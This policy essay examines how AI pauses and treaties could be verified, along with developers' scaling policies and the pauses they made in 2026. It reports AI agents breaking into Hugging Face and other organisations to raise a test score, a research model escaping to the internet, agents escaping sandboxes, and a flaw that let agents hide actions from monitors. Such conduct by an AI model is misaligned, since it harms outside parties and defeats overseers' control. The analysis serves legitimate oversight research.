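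Governments can also use satellites, intercepted messages and spies, none of which require the other side's permission. These methods suit large data centres, which take months to build and need a lot of electricity, but satellite images don't show what the chips inside are computing. A government may also be unwilling to publish its evidence, because that would reveal how it collected it. This is a serious problem if the evidence is meant to release the government from a restraint, since other parties would have to take its word that a rival had cheated.

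The table compares the main methods. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Method | What it detects best | Speed | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and inspections | Chips that leave a declared site | Hours with cameras, months between visits | Number and location of chips | Usable now with access |
| Records of training runs | Runs above a limit, unexplained chip time | Days if continuous, otherwise after the run | Research pace and methods | Simple records now; secure checks need research |
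| Evaluators inside a company | Test results, poor safeguards | Weeks to months | Unreleased models, code, internal data | Early trials |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Unpredictable | Anything employees know | Usable now with legal protection |
| National intelligence | New data centres, large purchases | Months before a new site opens | The government's own sources | In use |

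### Proving a halt and proving a deletion

If Alder really halts training, it can do a lot to convince Birch by cutting the power to a cluster, disconnecting the cables between chips and letting inspectors seal the room. Restarting would take time, and the chips and electricity it used would leave traces. But inspectors watching large clusters might still miss smaller experiments or the further training of a finished model.

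Deletion is much harder to prove, because Alder could erase every copy it has declared and keep another, and Birch would have no way to know. The trillion-weight model above fits on a single two-terabyte drive, which someone could keep in a drawer without using any electricity.

Inspectors can at least confirm that a particular copy of the model is gone. Before the deletion, they can compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the model they tested, to make sure Alder isn't deleting something else. They can then fill the drive with random data and ask for all of it back. If the drive has no spare capacity and no connection to another machine, it can return all the data only if the model has been overwritten. But this works only for drives that Alder hands over.

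Inspectors can be more confident that a model has been deleted if they were present before it existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring the building closely. They propose this for checking how a developer uses a model, but it would also help verify deletion. At 10 megabytes a second, copying the two-terabyte model out would take more than two days of continuous traffic, which a monitor could notice. Alder and Birch should therefore apply these controls to new models from the start of training. For existing models, the controls can't detect copies made before they were in place.

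Chip controls can also limit how a hidden copy could be used. Alder could hardly serve millions of customers in secret, but it would need only about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run one copy for its own researchers. A halt makes a hidden copy more valuable, because nobody else is training anything better. Birch should therefore treat a promise to delete as useful but unproven, and avoid any concession that would be disastrous if Alder had kept a copy.

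### How much checking states have accepted

States have never been completely certain of each other's compliance, so they have had to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the Soviet government saw every inspection as a spying risk. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements rather than calculations.

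A calculation can still show how much the choice between three and seven inspections a year mattered. Suppose there are 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would catch at least one test about 28 per cent of the time, and seven about 55 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. A government would still have to judge whether a 55 per cent chance is enough.

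The two countries also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a full ban could also point out, correctly, that a large cavity would muffle an explosion, but how much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments over what size of hidden training run monitors must be able to detect, and how reliably. He suggests that scientists from both sides test the methods together before governments commit to a position. Such work took two decades for nuclear tests, and an AI version would have to be much faster.

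*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, provides more systematic evidence. The paper came out of a two-day research event that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala held in April 2026, and it scores the verification provisions of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access count most. Whether inspections are automatic and how much of a weapon's life they cover count somewhat less. The score also includes the independence of the inspectors and provisions for national intelligence.

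START I, a 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic arms, scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57, the intermediate-range missile treaty at 54 and the Iran nuclear deal at 49. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to the political balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had equal reason and ability to demand inspections from each other.

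This is plausible, but one can't separate the effects of politics from those of the weapons' nature with 31 agreements. Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are easy to see and have no civilian use, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI falls in between, since a large cluster is easy to see but its purpose is not.

The scores also depend on weights that Miars and colleagues chose, though their online tool lets users change the weights. More seriously, the scores measure what a treaty provides for rather than what happens. New START gets 57 even though its inspections stopped in 2020. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17, although it allows its main members to inspect any station at any time. The scores therefore show roughly how treaties differ on paper, but they are a poor guide to how likely each one was to detect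 cheating.

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, another team at the event, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Their paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorts the agreements into four levels: verification by an independent body, reports that nobody checks, consultation only, and no oversight. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. The paper also counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

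The 40 per cent refers to agreements, although one of the article's headings applies it to weapons. An obscure agreement counts as much as New START, and the older ones predate satellites. The classification also seems loose in places. Tefera and colleagues include the SALT talks in their account of the growth of independent inspection, but the two superpowers checked the resulting limits with their own satellites. States may also still have monitored agreements that lacked formal oversight. The figure does suggest that states often sign agreements without agreeing how to check them, so an AI agreement could easily end up the same way.

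### Evaluators inside the companies

The main experiment in verification in late 2026 is voluntary and takes place inside companies. On 12 September, in its chief executive's essay on pacing AI development, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went wrong much earlier in development, so a trigger that depended on testing finished models would have come too late.

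On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, and NPR found no uniform rules for evaluators. An auditor who assesses safety practices has much less power than one who can order a halt.

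Anthropic had already named its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. It acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled way to fund such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, is therefore a more convincing choice. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that by 15 October it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

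OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

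The published terms support him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. They may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. In an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees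 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

These limits matter most for detecting concealment. An evaluator who sees only the models and employees OpenAI selects can check those, but has little chance of finding a model the company wants to hide. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo Research from reaching any definite finding.

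Outside investigators also have little time. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that three outside researchers had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If a company must halt within days of an alarm, outsiders will need to know its systems beforehand.

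### Whether an outsider may declare a trigger met

No outside evaluator appears to have the power to declare a developer's trigger met. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves that judgment to the company. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Transluce, an outside evaluator, will give its full findings to the same committee, so its warnings can at least reach people with authority over the company.

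The public may learn much less. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models most likely to meet a trigger first. OpenAI can also ask Transluce and Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence from their reports. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes the negotiations.

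METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November, came closest to an outside judgement on a trigger. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, separately from the embedded evaluations. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. This suggests that outsiders with enough data can assess both the speed of progress and its cause.

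METR's interval includes values above and below Anthropic's threshold of a sustained twofold acceleration. Doubled benchmark growth may also not mean doubled research progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, promised a separate report with the company's own analysis of where it stood. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others speed up.

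The evaluators do have one useful right, which is to report what they were unable to examine. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Alder and Birch could build on this by agreeing that a refusal leads to a wider inspection within a week. A refusal would not prove that a model had met the trigger, just as Japan's silence in 1938 did not prove the size of its battleships. But the agreement would discourage concealment without letting an evaluator halt a company on suspicion alone.

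## What AI developers promised and what they did

No outside evaluator can yet order an AI developer to stop, so the main restraint on a developer is its own policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on when they would halt training or hold back a model. In 2026 both companies paused some of their work, and OpenAI found for the first time that one of its models had reached the highest danger level in its policy.

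### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out AI Safety Levels with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. The original wording, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic restated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

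Taken literally, Anthropic's commitment was to revert to restraint, with no exception for competition. But the company could always amend the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Many people overlooked the warning and believed Anthropic had promised to stop alone if necessary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the precautions the company will take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. What remains of the pause commitment is in an appendix on competitors and applies to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

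Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty to delay also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument of this kind. The delay lasts until Anthropic's overall precautions are at least as good as theirs.

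Neither promise covers a rival that is close behind and either careless or too secretive to judge. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay if even one such rival exists. If four rivals were close behind and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of convincing Anthropic that its models were safe, there would be only about a 41 per cent chance that all four would succeed.

Anthropic's promise for when it leads may rarely apply either. The policy doesn't specify how many months make a significant lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else would soon have a similar model. Anthropic also judges all of this itself, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to do so confidently.

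Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective-action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Alder has the same problem when it grades its own models, and companies rarely admit to it.

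PC Gamer treated the change as the end of Anthropic's defining safety promise. Other critics thought the promise had never been worth much, because Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought it wise, and they could otherwise rewrite the policy. That seems a little harsh, since a company that rewrites a public promise at least has to explain itself. Some early supporters had valued such policies mainly as drafts for regulation, and had given up hope that governments would adopt them.

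The collective-action argument is strong against a long pause that rivals would ignore, but much weaker against a delay of a few weeks. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both made delays of that length without waiting for anyone else.

Anthropic replaced much of the old promise with disclosure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead despite a high risk from the industry as a whole, arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its models and precautions compare with its rivals' and what it has done to press for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Outsiders may learn more from these disclosures than from a pause clause that never takes effect, but disclosure doesn't reduce the danger by itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version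 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction.

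Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the company must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could specify these by describing them in writing, so this clause alone could allow development to resume before any had been built. Another part of the framework partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as after release.

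OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to detailed High standards for safeguards and security, but it has no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI left that standard for later because it had no Critical model in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High level for cybersecurity vague and said the Critical level sounded extremely high. OpenAI declared that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity less than 17 months after publishing that threshold.

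OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations. The framework was therefore in force when the company began testing GPT-6 Astra.

### The decision on Astra

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights, and did not halt Astra's development. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 18 August a significant number of Astra's training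 and testing jobs were still on hold, while others had resumed under the new controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence was fairly strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

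In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. A restricted release began on 3 September, with advanced cybersecurity work available at first only to a small group of testers. Because OpenAI declared the trigger met and the safeguards adequate on the same day, the halt in its framework never clearly applied.

OpenAI probably complied with the letter of the framework. The text required it to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, and it did so almost immediately. It could also argue that it had to halt only after its own finding on 1 September, and by then it had specified the safeguards. A stricter reader would reply that Astra presumably had most of these abilities on 7 August, when some of its development continued. The framework doesn't settle this because it doesn't specify how strongly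 OpenAI must suspect that a model has crossed a threshold before it has to halt.

The lack of a published Critical standard is harder to defend. OpenAI described the protections it had chosen for Astra, but without such a standard, nobody outside the company could check whether they were enough. OpenAI also declared Astra Critical under the April 2025 version of its framework, without first updating it as it had expected to.

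Some protections improved. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would also have to get past separate filters and monitoring, so the overall risk was lower, but OpenAI's figures don't show by how much.

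OpenAI also built traps modelled on the test in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI ran the trials itself and Astra may have recognised them as tests. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less reliable, so OpenAI shelved it later that month.

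The restrictions affected ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The company seems to have preferred many small false alarms among its customers to a complete halt in its own research.

OpenAI had already said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a new version, but it described stricter rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November. It now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal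 use and again before release. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access. These rules go further than the 2025 text in several respects, but a company can drop a practice described in a blog post more quietly than one in its main policy.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

A competitor's actions trigger some of the companies' promises. The table shows the direction in which each promise would move the company that made it.

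| Clause | Event | What the company does | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A careful rival is close to building AGI | Stops competing and helps the rival | Restraint |
| OpenAI's framework | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May loosen its own safeguards | Freedom of action |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic loses a significant lead | May end its delay | Freedom of action |
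| Anthropic's policy | All close rivals have strong safety measures | Delays until it matches them | Restraint |
| Anthropic's policy | A rival adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost | Tries to match it, without necessarily delaying | Tighter safeguards, but no pause |

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

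If Birch had made such a promise, Alder's success would give it a reason to stop racing, whereas a rival's success is usually a reason to speed up. Alder might also feel less pressure to cut corners, since its closest competitor would soon be helping it. But Birch would have to conclude that Alder was both ahead and careful, which competitors seldom believe of each other. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause.

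The promise also fits poorly with what OpenAI has said since. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in late November 2026 that they wanted many companies to succeed rather than a single winner. They proposed common safety standards for every developer. Under those standards, Birch could slow down without giving up its business to help Alder, which seems more realistic to ask of a large company.

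OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

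This is a fairly careful release clause. It sets a high standard of proof and stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level. Its weakness is judging the increase in risk one company at a time. Suppose Cedar's careless release creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in a year, and five other developers each add half a percentage point by loosening their safeguards in response. Each could call its own contribution small, although together they would have raised the risk by a quarter. OpenAI did not rely on this clause when it announced Astra's safeguards, so nobody yet knows how it would apply the conditions.

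Anthropic's exemption from delaying when it loses its lead has fewer conditions. Once Anthropic believes the lead has gone, the appendix no longer requires it to delay, even if another week would be enough to finish an important safeguard. A rival could also trigger the exemption by exaggerating its progress. A duty that shrank with the lead would be safer. For example, a company two months ahead might have to delay for up to one month, which would give it time for safety work and leave it at least half of its lead.

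### Pauses that no policy required

The companies' most visible reversions to restraint in 2026 followed break-ins and escapes by their own models, except for one that followed no particular event. The companies' capability thresholds triggered none of them. Several of these reversions involved stopping reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well.

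| Company and time | Event | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Agents broke into Hugging Face | RL on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Secure environments, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment | RL after two weeks; largest run on 28 August |
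| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | RL and internal use of frontier models | Tests of OpenAI's own defences | Repairs to security, monitoring and shutdown systems | 1 October |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Riskier RL environments; outside cyber tests | Other training | Stronger safeguards | After several weeks; no exact date appears to be public |
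| Anthropic, November | None | The start of training for the next frontier model | Sale of existing models | Better security and alignment | Planned for January 2027 |

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents in the July incident attacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. The agents were apparently trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of the month, Altman had said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training.

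OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each job before letting it resume. The two-week pause in RL also affected some training of Astra, although Astra had played no part in the attack. The largest run, for future versions of Astra, restarted four days before OpenAI declared the current version Critical. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

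The pause was therefore real but partial, and it ended in stages. That makes sense for a company repairing its systems, because researchers need to run some models to test the repairs. But a rival would find such a pause much harder to verify than a full shutdown, because Birch would have to check that Alder was using its clusters only for runs that met a new security standard.

Anthropic's pause in August was even narrower. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes of pace a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Fortune, 2026). He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

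OpenAI's September pause supports his point about prevention. On 20 September, less than a month after the largest run had restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences during the pause. Despite the August repairs, the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape from their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted after 11 days, this time without internet access for the models in training.

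OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

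The late announcement mattered little because OpenAI had begun the pause alone. If Birch had paused in return, it would have stayed paused for three weeks after Alder restarted. An agreement between them should therefore require notice before a restart, early enough for the other side to object or inspect the repairs.

None of these pauses had a measurable relaxation condition. "More evidence of alignment" could mean one good test or a year of them, and OpenAI decided when it had enough. Vague conditions let a company respond to problems it discovers during the pause, as OpenAI did in September. But they also let it restart when the pause hurts its business too much, and an outsider would have difficulty telling which had happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that the September pause hurt its competitive position.

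Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted Anthropic's delay in November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay affects pretraining, the first stage of training, and will last at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to better protect the company's model weights and improve its models' alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving over 100 more. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

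If Anthropic's nearest rival was three months behind, a six-week delay would give up half of its lead. That is a lot to give up for a company that had said in February that it could not promise to pause alone. The delay is consistent with that statement because Anthropic chose its length and can shorten it if a rival moves ahead. Promising in advance to stop for as long as safety required would be much riskier. But the delay suggests that leading companies can hold back on their own somewhat more than their policies require.

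OpenAI's written framework contributed little to its response to the break-ins. If safeguards don't work as expected, the framework requires the company to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to stop anything in the meantime. In August OpenAI added a rule that is much closer to a tripwire. Automated monitors watch RL training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't.

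This rule avoids several of the usual weaknesses because the default is to stop, the deadline is short, and nobody has to persuade an executive that a model is dangerous. But the monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covers. The rule's main limitation is that it stops only one activity while the rest of the company carries on. Alder and Birch could extend it by agreeing that, say, three confirmed breaches in a month would pause all training of that kind.

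### Do thresholds move when models approach them?

Critics often say that developers redraw a threshold once their models come near it, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic's policy originally required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. In 2024 Anthropic replaced that requirement with more tests and faster preparation. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, and allowed itself six months instead of three to keep improving a model after training before a full reassessment. Version 3.0 of the policy then narrowed its commitment to pause.

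OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), barred the company from releasing a model whose risk was above medium after safeguards. In the 2025 version, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels and allowed the release of High models with sufficient safeguards. This change may be smaller than it looks, because good enough safeguards could have brought a High model down to medium under the old rule. But the medium limit at least implied a maximum level of remaining risk, whereas OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are "sufficient".

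The 2025 version also dropped persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks. Under the 2023 version, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI argued in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society needed to deal with it more broadly. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society had to do part of the work but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its own.

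The companies reply that they drew the early thresholds badly. Anthropic concluded that the self-copying abilities it had first described would not justify the stricter safeguards. It also found that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that testing every three months forced staff to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. These explanations are plausible, because developers had very little experience with such policies in 2023 and a threshold that stops harmless models would soon lose support.

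Revisions have also gone in both directions. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels, and in April 2026 it added a further tier of "tracked" capability levels in some fields. Astra is perhaps the best evidence against the simple charge that developers raise thresholds as their models approach them. OpenAI left the Critical threshold in place and declared it met, although the finding was commercially inconvenient. But OpenAI had never settled which safeguards would be enough to avoid a halt, so it had flexibility in how it responded.

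One proposed remedy, the retroactive if-then commitment, would have developers act as though they had written their commitments several years ago, before they had models to lose. In 2020, for example, a developer might have promised to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its trainers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so the proposal calls for a pause until AI safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have fully put them in place. A model need not have met the condition exactly, because a developer should act when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

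The idea is useful as a check on complacency, since people get used to behaviour that would have alarmed them a few years earlier. It has serious problems as a binding trigger. Nobody made these promises in 2020, and anyone who writes them now can choose conditions that models have already met. A list from 2019 might well have included writing convincing fake news, because OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 that year partly out of fear that it would be used for this. Few people would now halt AI development over that alone. The condition for ending the pause is also very hard to meet, since researchers who disagree about the danger may never agree on the safeguards.

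A more practical version would use promises that companies have actually made. For each new model, Anthropic could publish what its 2023 policy would have required, and OpenAI could do the same with its 2023 framework. Neither would have to follow a threshold it now considers mistaken, but outsiders could see how often a revision had changed the outcome.

Developers could also limit when a revision takes effect. Alder and Birch might agree that a looser threshold applies only to models whose training begins at least six months after they announce it, while a stricter one applies immediately. This would let a company correct a bad threshold, but not exempt a model that had just reached it.

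## Proposed AI agreements: what triggers them, what follows and how they end

When one developer's model reaches a danger level set in that developer's own policy, no other developer has to stop, so researchers have proposed agreements that would bind several developers or states at once. Some would require a stop only after a danger sign appears, while others would impose limits immediately. Their designers have mostly given more thought to how the restrictions begin than to how they end.

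### A pause shared among developers

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model shows one, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the result and also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it did what it did, and puts safeguards in place.
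5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

The pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, so the scheme includes a partial rollback. The rollback works only if participants keep the weights of their frontier models private.

The baseline is whatever models are not "similar" to the dangerous one, rather than a set date or number. Alaga and Schuett don't define "similar", though they mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. If one of Alder's models broke into 15 of the 20 simulated networks, Birch could argue that its own model wasn't similar because it had a different architecture and used 30 per cent less compute. Requiring Birch to run the same 20 exercises would be better, because the companies fear a model's ability to break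 into networks, whatever its architecture.

The danger threshold is also left open. Alaga and Schuett want it to be high, because a pause is so intrusive, and they suggest a stricter standard for resuming work. A stricter standard makes work less likely to resume because of a chance low score. Suppose Alder's model has a 55 per cent chance of completing each exercise, independently of the others, and has just triggered a pause by completing 12. If Alder ran the test again, the same model would have about a 59 per cent chance of scoring below 12. If it had to score 8 or less before work could resume, the chance would be about 13 per cent.

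Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public may apply pressure | Each developer |
| Contract among developers | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
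| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. Under a contract, a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. For example, a developer that would lose $2 billion from a three-month pause would do better by paying a $500 million penalty. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor is close to the best compromise between what society needs and what developers might accept, and they want a legal requirement eventually. But developers may be reluctant to let one auditor make judgements that could cost them billions. A company might also try to trigger a pause to catch up with its rivals or to protect its lead.

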